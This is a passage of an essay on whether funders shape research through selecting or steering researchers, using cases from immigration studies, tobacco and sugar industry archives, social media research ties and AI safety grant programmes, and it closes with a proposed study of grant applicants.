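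A Substack essay, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how four teams could drop out of the comparison without being deleted from the data. Borjas and Breznau gave each disciplinary category its own constant, much as Rao did with topics. Some categories contained only one team. The constant for such a category absorbs whatever that team found, because there is no other team to compare it with, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. When the categories were broad enough to compare the four teams with others, the effect vanished.

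The essay also reports that the ideology effect was not statistically significant in 81 of the 84 models that Auspurg and Brüderl ran. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, at the lenient 10% level. Both counts can be right, because each side decided which models to include. The models in each set are not independent tests, because they all reuse the same 71 teams.

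In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say that the critics have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction. They also point out that their article acknowledged its small sample and other limitations. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, which they take as a sign that the critics may be biased. But people who check other people's work may choose studies that already look doubtful, which would produce the same record without any bias. The critics' record also has no bearing on whether the four teams belong in the comparison.

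With only nine anti-immigration teams, a result that depends on how four teams are classified is too fragile to establish that ideology affects findings, whether the treatment of those teams was an error or a defensible choice. Borjas and Breznau did try other ways of coding disciplines and reported similar results. One used only the lead researcher's discipline, which supports their finding. Another divided the 71 teams among 28 combinations of disciplines, which probably left even more teams alone in their category.

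The criticism does not establish the opposite either. If the corrected estimate is about as imprecise as the original, its 95% interval would extend roughly six points in each direction, so even an estimate near zero would be compatible with a difference of several points between the two kinds of team.

Even in Borjas and Breznau's own data, researchers' opinions predicted individual findings poorly. In their main regressions, ideology and all the control variables together explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the estimates. Of the models that pro-immigration teams produced, 5.9% showed a significant positive effect, compared with 3.7% for anti-immigration teams. A funder who wanted a significant positive result and hired only pro-immigration teams would usually not have got one. No difference in these data is nearly as large as the one between 80% and 20% in the example of the hundred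 researchers.

Before they began, the researchers also said whether they thought immigration reduced support for social programmes. According to Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), this belief had no significant effect on the researchers' findings and was almost unrelated to their views on immigration laws (correlation −0.08). A funder that picked researchers by the answer those researchers expected would apparently have gained nothing.

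This does not refute selection as Holman and Bruner describe it, because the company in their model selects methods and does not need to know anyone's politics. Their model requires that competent researchers use methods diverse enough to give different answers, and the immigration project supports this. A funder who had seen the teams' earlier results could have picked teams whose methods suited it, whatever their views. The project does not show whether a team that produced a high estimate on this question would also produce one on the next, and this kind of selection depends on such consistency.

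### From a scoring task to an open-ended grant

Of the three experiments, the forensic one provides the firmest evidence that the side that hires experts can change what at least some of them conclude. The Gujarat experiment shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them much more truthful, but not which change matters most. The immigration project shows that honest disagreement over methods gives a funder plenty to select from, but not how well opinions predict results. None of the three involved a grant for open-ended research, where the opportunity and pressure are different.

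We might expect steering to be stronger in open-ended research than in the forensic experiment, because researchers have more choices to make. A forensic expert receives the file, the scale and the deadline, but a researcher with a safety grant may choose the question, the models, the measure of harm, the threshold for concern and when to stop. The difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R suggests that allegiance increases with the room for judgement, and the immigration teams show how much room there is even when everyone has the same data and hypothesis. The pressure may also be stronger. In the forensic experiment, the lawyer spoke for 15 minutes and the pay was at most $400, whereas a grant can last for months, cover a salary and come up for renewal.

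Other differences point the other way. Unlike the forensic experts, a researcher may have to guess which finding would suit the funder. A commenter on the Substack essay noted that a finding that immigration increases support for welfare is not clearly pro-immigration, because libertarians who favour immigration may hope that it reduces that support. A safety researcher also usually publishes under her own name, and colleagues may try to repeat the work, whereas the experts in the experiment had no reason to expect anyone to challenge their scores.

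In court, however, the other side can hire its own expert, so a judge may notice that two professionals disagree about the same man. A developer-funded study often has no counterpart paid for by someone with the opposite interest, so if its conclusion has shifted by half a standard deviation, readers have no second result to compare it with.

Finally, the forensic experiment measures the average effect of randomly assigning experts to a side, whereas a developer chooses its grantees. If the developer picks friendly researchers, steering will be weaker than in the experiment, for the same reason that pressure moved so few of the grantees in case A. If it picks people who have no settled view or badly need the money, steering could be stronger.

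## What internal documents and researchers' own accounts reveal

Companies often write down why they are funding someone and what they would like changed in a draft. When those documents become public, historians can read the companies' reasons directly instead of inferring them from statistics. Drafts can also supply part of the number missing from the formula, which is what funded researchers would have found without the money. If a researcher reaches one conclusion, hears from the company and then publishes another, we can compare two findings by the same person on much the same evidence.

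### A conclusion that changed between drafts

In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review possible risk factors for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). His first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and exposure to smoke after birth were each an independent risk factor. Tong, England and Glantz found in *Changing Conclusions on Secondhand Smoke in a Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Review* (2005) that he changed his conclusions after the company's scientific executives sent comments and met him.

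This is steering, though selection may also have played a part, since UCSF's *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005) reports that Philip Morris had sought Sullivan out. The first draft shows that choosing him had not been enough to get the conclusion the company wanted. There may have been even more steering than the gap between the drafts suggests, because Philip Morris was already paying Sullivan when he wrote the first one. But an independent referee might have raised some of the same points.

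The review appeared in a medical journal in 2001. It disclosed Philip Morris's funding but not the executives' contributions, and other papers had cited it at least 19 times by 2004, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*. Even a careful reader could not have known that the conclusion had changed. But Sullivan was a consultant writing a commissioned review, so the company had more opportunity to intervene than it would with most research grants.

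### What tobacco companies wanted from their grants

The tobacco industry's oldest grant programme began as a plan for selection. In 1954, the heads of the largest US companies set up the research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, they aimed to amplify scientists who already doubted that smoking caused disease, partly by funding research. This founding strategy doesn't show how the Council chose each grantee, or whether grants later kept doubters from changing their minds.

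Philip Morris's External Research Program, which came much later, looks more like an AI developer's grant scheme. Shortly before the US Institute of Medicine published a tobacco report commissioned by the FDA, the company sent identical letters to nine members of the report's committee, inviting them to apply for grants. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, planned to apply, but his university's president, Kern Wildenthal, stopped him. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* quotes Wildenthal's written explanation that Philip Morris would use peer review and would not control publications, but that it kept "final approval" over grants and the programme existed for the company's benefit.

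Under those terms Philip Morris could select its grantees but could not openly suppress what they found. Even if independent experts ranked every application on merit, the company could still choose convenient ones from near the top. The invitations also gave nine people who were judging the industry a reason to think about future funding, though an invitation is not evidence that anyone changed the report.

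In other cases the recorded reasons are less revealing. The tobacco industry also funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. In a 1997 draft, the Center's reasons for funding work on asthma and allergy included that asthma was increasing, especially in inner cities, and could be fatal. A health charity might have given the same reasons. But *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* concludes that the Center funded research that played down the harm from smoke, and notes that Philip Morris had been citing studies that linked children's symptoms to damp, infections, heredity and gas cooking. If that conclusion is right, the Center was selecting research questions at least as much as researchers.

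The 16 Cities Study, which measured exposure to secondhand smoke at work and at home, is harder to classify as selection or steering. R.J. Reynolds originated it as part of an industry plan to block a US workplace rule on smoking, and controlled much of the research throughout, according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not. If exposure averaged 10 units in unrestricted workplaces, 2 in restricted ones and 8 in smokers' homes, the average across equal numbers of each kind of workplace would be 6. Work would then look safer than home, even though unrestricted workplaces had the highest exposure. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that the same data, presented differently, support smoke-free workplaces, and that the researchers never clearly disclosed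 the company's part in the design.

This was steering if the researchers would have kept the two kinds of workplace apart in a study of their own. But without R.J. Reynolds there would have been no such study, and we cannot infer from the company's control of the design how the researchers would have analysed the data if left alone.

### A sugar study that lost its funding

In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, began paying for rat experiments at the University of Birmingham to find out whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch seemed to affect blood fats differently. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes the project using the industry's internal papers. The Foundation consulted the head of a department at Birmingham about the design and chose his colleague W.F.R. Pover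 to lead the work. Nothing in the paper suggests that the Foundation picked Pover for his opinion of sugar.

The results did not suit the Foundation. In an early experiment, the urine of sugar-fed rats contained less of a substance that inhibits an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported that rats raised without gut bacteria had much lower levels of triglycerides, a kind of blood fat, on a high-sugar diet. He planned to expose the same rats to bacteria next. A rise in their triglycerides would have shown that bacteria helped turn sugar into fat in the blood.

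He needed 12 more weeks of funding. In September the Foundation's vice-president of research, John Hickson, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil". The Foundation, which had spent $29,304 on 27 months of work, let the grant end. Kearns and colleagues found no published results from the project.

This looks like selective renewal. Pover apparently reported what he found, so there is no sign of steering, but the Foundation could see from his reports which way the study was heading. It may also have been result filtering, depending on why nothing appeared in print. Kearns and colleagues think it plausible that the Foundation expected to prevent publication by ending the grant, since it knew Pover had no other funder lined up. They also accept that Pover may have failed to find money in time, or finished the work and been unable to publish it. Hickson's "nil" is also ambiguous,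 because he was reviewing the whole research programme during a reorganisation, and Pover's project had already run late and needed an extension.

The same trade body paid for a more famous review, published by Harvard nutritionists in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. According to *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), the nutritionists blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* describes how the Foundation initiated the review, set an objective of protecting sugar's reputation and examined drafts.

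That sounds like the SIDS case, but a funder can examine a draft without changing its conclusion. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) reports that the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer say they found no "smoking gun" and argue that other scholars misread the order of events. Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues reply in *The sugar industry’s influence on policy* (2018) that the Harvard authors applied a double standard to the evidence on sugar.

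Both sides could be right, because a double standard does not show where the bias came from. Mark Hegsted, one of the Harvard authors, had his own reasons to doubt the case against sugar. By 1965, when the Foundation first sponsored the review, he and his colleagues had run a trial in which high-sugar and high-starch diets had the same effect on cholesterol, although earlier trials by others had found a difference. This made him an excellent choice for a funder that wanted a sympathetic reviewer. Selection explains this case at least as well as steering does, and the two are hard to tell apart without a draft from before the Foundation's involvement.

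### Changing the question

Many of the dealings in these files concern which questions researchers study. The formula leaves this out, because Y is a finding on one fixed question. In a 2018 review in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Alice Fabbri and colleagues found 36 articles on industry's influence on research agendas. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) summarises them. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour research that leads to something it can sell. Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and showed that companies promoted research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits.

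The other ten articles drew on researchers' own accounts. Those with industry funding tended to shift towards applied, commercially useful work. Opinions differed on whether industry should help set research agendas, and researchers who accepted its money tended to be more comfortable with the idea. We can't tell from this whether accepting the money changed their views or they already held them.

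Internal documents can also contradict a company's public statements. In talking points for a 2012 conference on physical activity, Coca-Cola claimed to have no role in its sponsored researchers' choice of topics. Emails show that one of its executives helped choose their topics for that conference and the 2014 one, according to *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*. The emails show influence over what the researchers talked about, but they do not show that anyone altered a finding.

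### How often researchers report pressure

Archives can establish that something happened but not how common it is, which surveys are better suited to measure. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve health behaviour, such as diet or smoking. Half replied, and 98 answered questions about seven kinds of pressure from the funder. Eighteen of them (18%) reported at least one. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to publish because it considered the results unfavourable, and six said it had asked them to alter their conclusions. The figure would be 9% if none of those who did not reply had experienced pressure, and 59% if all of them had.

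None of these reports came from a trial funded by industry alone. Most involved government agencies, some of which run or advise on the programmes that the trials assess, so a public funder with a stake in the answer may pressure researchers too. But the absence of industry-only cases means little, because the study's percentages imply that only about six trials had purely industry or charity funding. Even if 18% of such trials involved pressure, there would be a 30% chance of finding none among six.

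In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) surveyed lead academic authors from 200 recent trials that industry had fully funded, nearly all published in three leading medical journals. Eighty answered. About a third said academics had the final say on the design. Fifty-two said academics alone had the final say on the published paper, though 40 of those papers had company employees among their authors. Only three reported that the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements, mostly minor. One author had insisted on a placebo group that the sponsor did not want, and got it.

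The low rate of conflict could mean that companies rarely steer academics, that they choose academics who agree with them, or that they settle the important questions in the design, leaving little to argue about later. Of the 200 lead authors, 83% had other financial ties to the company behind their trial, and only one of the 80 who answered ruled out working with it again. A researcher such as Winkle, whose contracts the drug companies cancelled, is unlikely to appear in a sample like this.

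Seventeen of the 80 also described work by company or contractor staff that the published paper did not fully report. A study of AI safety grants that relied on printed statements about each funder's role could therefore miss some funder involvement.

### Missing papers and missing people

The archives cover a skewed sample of companies. Lawsuits in the 1990s released more than 70 million pages of tobacco industry documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* found that at least 224 of 361 health studies based on internal company documents used tobacco papers. People sue companies they believe have harmed them, and their lawyers ask for the papers most likely to prove it. A company that gave unconditional grants would seldom have to release its files, so the archives make misconduct look more typical than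 it is.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes one exception, in which a researcher working on an earlier study of the industry's influence on dental research found 319 documents among a dead chemist's papers in a university archive. Such a find depends on what one adviser happened to keep. The interpretations are not fully independent either, because Stanton Glantz co-wrote the studies of the SIDS review, the 16 Cities Study and the Birmingham rats. A habit of reading company papers in the worst light could affect all three.

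In a survey, a researcher can report that a funder asked her to change a conclusion, but she may not notice that she chose a more lenient threshold with the next grant in mind. The forensic experts, who doubted that allegiance applied to them, would probably have reported no pressure. Surveys that start from published trials also leave out studies that a funder suppressed entirely, people whose applications failed and critics who never applied. Gazdar could have described being turned down by the Council for Tobacco Research and then courted by Philip Morris, but a survey of grantees would not have reached him.

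No comparable collection of internal documents about AI developers' grants to outside researchers appears to have become public as of October 2026. Developers have published calls for proposals, selection criteria and some terms on publication, but these include only the reasons a company is willing to make public. The lack of damaging documents is weak evidence that the grants are free of improper influence, because the tobacco companies had been funding research for about forty years before the courts opened their files.

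## What is known about company-funded research on AI and social media

Without companies' internal documents, outsiders have to work from published articles, funding statements, lists of award winners and researchers' CVs. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues used such records in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) to trace researchers' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms.

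The researchers collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors in total, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for years in which each author had received funding from one of the four companies, worked for it or collaborated with its employees. They counted an article as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

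By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed, but a reader could identify one from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% includes any article with at least one author tied to a company, even if the article never mentioned that company's platform. The most common tie was collaboration, so the figure is not the share of articles that companies paid for. But the method also misses a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

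Only 21% of authors had a tie, which is compatible with ties in half of the articles because articles usually have several authors. If each of an article's four authors has an independent 21% chance of a tie, there is a 61% chance that at least one author has a tie.

Some editors and reviewers had ties too. Of the articles with an academic editor, 35% went to an editor with a tie recent enough to need disclosure, and none of the published articles mentioned it. In total, 194 of the 295 articles had an author or editor with ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues then added an estimate for anonymous reviewers and concluded that only about one article in five was free of ties. This conclusion is less secure because it relies on 82 reviewers who let journals publish their names, about 30% of whom had ties, and anonymous reviewers may be different.

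(Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose some links of their own. Google and Meta paid for accommodation when two of them attended conferences, and Microsoft has given money and computing credits to a centre where the same two work.)

### Why a few researchers have most of the support

Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured how widely companies spread their support by counting company-years. A researcher who had three years of funding from Meta and two years of collaboration with Google would have five. The average across all authors was 1.27 and the highest total was 33. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything, was 0.919. The top tenth of authors had 79% of all company-years.

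Much of this inequality comes from the large majority of authors who have no ties at all. If 79% of authors had nothing and the rest had exactly equal amounts, the coefficient would already be 0.79. (The two reported figures cannot both be exact, since the coefficient could not exceed 0.916 if the top tenth had 79%. Support was highly concentrated either way.)

In the study, authors with three or more of these articles probably had an industry tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This concentration is consistent with selection, since a company that wants to strengthen researchers whose work suits it has no reason to spread its money evenly. Under industrial selection, those researchers would become prominent.

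But companies could also concentrate their support without considering anyone's views, by approaching researchers who are already famous or continuing to work with people they know. Concentrated support is also consistent with steering, because a long relationship gives a company more opportunity to influence a researcher. Suppose a company supports 10 researchers out of 1,000 for ten years each. The Gini coefficient will be 0.99 whether the company picked 10 researchers who already agreed with it or picked 10 at random and persuaded them all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also give no equivalent figure for public grants, which may be concentrated too.

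Articles with ties to companies received about twice as much attention as the others, in citations, policy documents, news and social media. This could be because companies gave the authors better data or publicised the results, or because the authors were better known. The extra attention can bias what readers learn even if funding has changed nobody's conclusions, as in case A.

### More work on users than on platforms

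Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the articles into five topics by comparing their references. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics. Ties in the other three topics (mental health, social networks and political behaviour) were about as common as in the whole collection. The misinformation articles often described experiments on people sharing false headlines, while the platform articles used more terms about network structure and dynamics.

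A social media company might well prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its own design. This would be a form of the industrial distraction that O'Connor and Freeborn modelled, in which accurate research on one cause draws attention away from another. There were nearly twice as many articles on misinformation as on platforms, but the misinformation articles received only half as many citations each, so the two topics had similar citation totals. The misinformation articles received considerably more public attention overall.

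Selection and steering could both produce this pattern. Suppose 50 researchers study users, 50 study platforms, and a company funds 20 of the 100. It might pick 15 who study users and 5 who study platforms, without changing what any of them study. Or it might pick 10 of each and persuade 5 of the platform researchers to switch. Either way, 75% of the funded researchers study users, but across the whole field, 50 people study users in the first case and 55 in the second.

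Access to data could also explain the pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that companies have mostly shared data about what users do and have given independent researchers no tools for probing the platforms' algorithms directly. A researcher who works with company data may therefore study users because that is what the data cover.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether ties change researchers' priorities or companies choose researchers whose priorities already suit them. They also do not know whether prominence leads to ties or ties lead to prominence. They recorded the articles' topics but not whether the conclusions favoured a company, so their study does not show a funding effect as defined here. The articles with ties could be just as critical of the platforms as other articles on the same topic.

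Their earlier paper describes one way conclusions might differ within a topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of statistical significance in several studies involving Meta. An internal study of benefits to users' well-being accepted p-values below 0.1, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as large if there were no effect. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, corrected for the number of effects they tested. One of them found that people who stopped using the platform voted less for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the result did not count as significant, though it would have met the well-being study's threshold. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the researchers may have insisted on it themselves. But a company could look good if researchers applied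 the strict standard mainly to harms.

### Citations of AI papers and the views of safety researchers

Company-funded AI papers are also more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using acknowledgements to identify each paper's funders. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers were also somewhat more likely to cite one another.

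These figures cover funding and citations, and don't show whether the papers' conclusions suited the companies. Many AI papers introduce a technique and have no obvious conclusion for or against a funder. The citation gap could mean that companies fund the best researchers, that their money pays for larger experiments, or that a famous company's name draws more attention to the work. The data also end before developers set up the safety grant programmes of recent years. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study on a subject closer to safety, which counted financial ties, as the 49% figure for social media does. It found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in top journals had at least one author with such ties to large technology companies.

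In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research on human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect users. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Researchers in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it, and the biggest obstacles were lack of time and money. One interviewee could not run a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

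Some interviewees distrusted company research. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that much of the evidence from AI companies comes from organisations with a business reason to make their models look robust. This is one person's opinion of the companies' own studies, and the survey had no question about whether grants had changed anyone's conclusions. People who work for AI companies were also underrepresented.

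Bo and colleagues describe one way grants could shape research before anyone applies. They argue that calls for technical proposals, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK's Alignment Project, discourage researchers who study people. Staying away would be self-selection, and proposing a technical project instead would be anticipatory adjustment. They offer this as an argument for broader calls and did not measure how many proposals the existing calls had deterred.

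None of these three studies compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI safety researchers. That comparison would require knowing which researchers asked AI developers for money and which received it.

### Who pays for safety grants and who chooses

The main programmes differ in how much control developers have over the choice of researchers. OpenAI funds its own grants and, at least for those on mental health, judged the applications. It also gives money to others to distribute. The $2 million it pledged in November 2026 for research on AI and children goes to an international scientific network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

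The AI Safety Fund pools money from the four companies that helped found the Frontier Model Forum and from philanthropic donors. These donors originally included two foundations, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the grants website Granted AI. The plan also included an advisory board to guide the fund's priorities. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached itself, without an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That round therefore had no rejected applicants to compare with the grantees. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 more grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals and given over $5 million in total. The Forum, which now manages the fund, plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

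The Alignment Project gives developers less control because a government body runs it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Institute chose the first grantees. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team. It then helped these applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

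OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, enough to pay for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant of about £450,000. Because the money is pooled, OpenAI's share can't be traced to particular projects, and a grantee would find it hard to know which company to please. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the programme since its launch in July 2025, so first-round applicants could already have had those two companies in mind.

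At least one of the grants funded research that differs from the main developers' approach. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. A fund that wanted only to endorse developers' existing methods would be unlikely to support this work, though the other grants could still reflect selection.

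The Institute had said a second round would open in summer 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

Anthropic supports outside researchers more directly. Its Fellows Program began with a plan to pay 10 to 15 people for six months and match them with mentors from its staff. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million programme for research on how AI affects users' well-being. Grantees receive money, access to models and technical help. Anthropic says they will work fully independently, and they will publish their evaluations for any developer to use.

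| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mental health grants | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers and experts | Over 1,000 | Up to $2 million |
| AI Safety Fund, grants announced in December 2025 | Four developers and philanthropies | Fund managed by the Frontier Model Forum | Over 100 | 11 grants, over $5 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | Governments, companies and philanthropies | UK AI Security Institute, with outside experts | Over 800 | 60 grants, £27 million |
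| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Anthropic | Anthropic | – | 10 to 15 places planned |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

None of these funders appears to publish a list of the applicants it rejected. They presumably keep the applications, but the UK AI Security Institute, for example, has not said in its announcements whether it tracks what unsuccessful applicants go on to do. Without knowing who was rejected, we cannot tell whether the winners were friendlier to developers than the other applicants.

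Much larger sums may follow. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new fund for the public benefit (Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)). Anthropic will own the fund outright and mentions donations to nonprofits and help for workers among the possible uses. It has not yet announced how it will govern the fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could affect many organisations that study AI, though so far it is not a safety grant programme.

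### Access and jobs can work like money

A safety researcher may care more about access to an unreleased model than about a grant. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its work from the inside. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and saved versions of models, and talk to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can choose who does this research much as it would choose grantees.

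OpenAI also limits the access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised this rule and the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An assessor who hopes for deeper access is in a similar position to a grantee who hopes for renewal.

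An organisation can depend on developers in more than one way. Apollo, for example, was also among the 11 grantees of the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributes. The grant is not evidence that Apollo's conclusions favour OpenAI, but someone who recorded only OpenAI's direct grants would miss both links.

Social media research shows the risk of relying on companies for access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team in the company's study of the 2020 election. The two could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Companies can also withdraw access, as when X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

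The prospect of a job may be an even stronger incentive. Anthropic says that more than 40% of its first group of fellows later joined the company full time and over 80% produced papers. The company may have hired the best researchers, since working with people for six months is a good way to judge them. But a fellow who wants to stay has a reason to produce work that her mentors like, even if nobody asks her to. The same problem arises with the central bank economists, whose careers went better when they reported larger effects.

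Leaving out access and jobs would make a funding effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 20 researchers have grants and 80 do not, and 20 of those 80 depend on a developer for access. Researchers with grants or this kind of access report favourably 80% of the time, and the other 60 do so 50% of the time. The favourable share among all researchers without grants is then 57.5%. Comparing researchers by grants alone would show a gap of 22.5 points, but the gap between those who depend on developers and those who do not is 30 points.

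### Which findings favour a developer?

A drug company wants its drug to work, but what an AI developer wants from safety research is much less clear. Anthropic itself says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Straits Times reports, and its share prospectus has about 80 pages on risk factors. We therefore cannot count every finding that AI is dangerous as unfavourable to a developer, because some support what the company already says in public and may make its safety work look more valuable.

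Researchers might instead agree with a developer about whether a particular product is safe enough. This kind of agreement is the closest to that in a drug trial, and the developer's interest is fairly clear. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A study that found serious flaws in OpenAI's safeguards could hurt the company in such a case.

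The agreement might also concern which remedies work. OpenAI, for example, believes in iterative deployment, or releasing more capable systems gradually while strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI says this reveals problems early. A study that supported this claim would suit OpenAI even if it described the problems as severe, but a study that found some dangers appear only after release, when it is too late to correct them, would not.

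The choice of definition can reverse the result. Suppose 20 funded and 80 unfunded researchers each test a developer's model for flaws, and those who find one test whether the developer's methods can fix it.

| Finding | Funded studies | Unfunded studies |
|---|---|---|
| No serious flaw | 4 | 24 |
| A serious flaw that the developer's methods can fix | 12 | 24 |
| A serious flaw that they cannot fix | 4 | 32 |

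If only the first finding counts as favourable, 20% of funded studies and 30% of unfunded studies favour the developer, so funding appears to make researchers harsher. If the second also counts, the shares are 80% and 60%, and funding appears to make them more lenient. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue that developers' grants are harmless or that they are harmful, depending on which definition they chose.

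It is even harder to tell which findings about regulation would suit a funder. A finding that new rules are urgent might threaten a developer's plans, or it might help a large company that can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot. Developers may disagree with one another, as may the safety researchers and sales staff within one company. Anyone studying funded research on regulation would need to find out what each company wanted at the time, preferably from something it published before the research began.

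Finally, a grant programme can favour a developer's general approach without favouring any particular finding. Anthropic lists seven research areas for its fellows, including mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI security and model welfare. All seven presuppose that companies will keep building advanced models. A researcher who thinks they should stop may still do good work in one of these areas, but she would not be using her fellowship to study whether stopping is the better policy. This gap resembles the shortage of industry ties in research on platform dynamics, and comparing findings within the seven areas would not reveal it.

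A developer may also want some disagreement. OpenAI says that outside researchers should test diverse assumptions and explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that their work would matter if today's dominant methods failed. If it funds research on that principle, a grantee who rejects OpenAI's methods may be the kind of researcher it hoped to support, and her criticism would not show that she had resisted its influence.

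## How the question could be tested on AI safety grants

Every grant programme already has a list of everyone who applied to it, which outsiders cannot compile for a developer's funding. A programme could use its list to measure selection and steering separately. It would have to record what applicants think before choosing whom to fund, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those views after the applicants have the money.

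The study could run as follows:

1. Before the decision, every applicant answers the same questions about the developer's safeguards and methods, and describes the tests and thresholds he or she plans to use.
2. An outside team publishes its outcome measures and its plan for analysing them.
3. The programme awards its grants in a way that makes at least some winners and losers comparable.
4. The team follows winners and losers for two or three years and collects their papers, along with drafts and reports that never reached a journal.
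5. Readers who do not know who had funding rate how far each piece of work favours the developer.

The most important step is to include rejected applicants in the study. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes why studies of peer review that look only at funded projects can't tell whether reviewers' scores predict success: the low-scoring projects were rejected before anyone could see how they would turn out. Similarly, if a developer has turned down sceptics, studying its grantees can't tell us what a sceptic would have found without its money.

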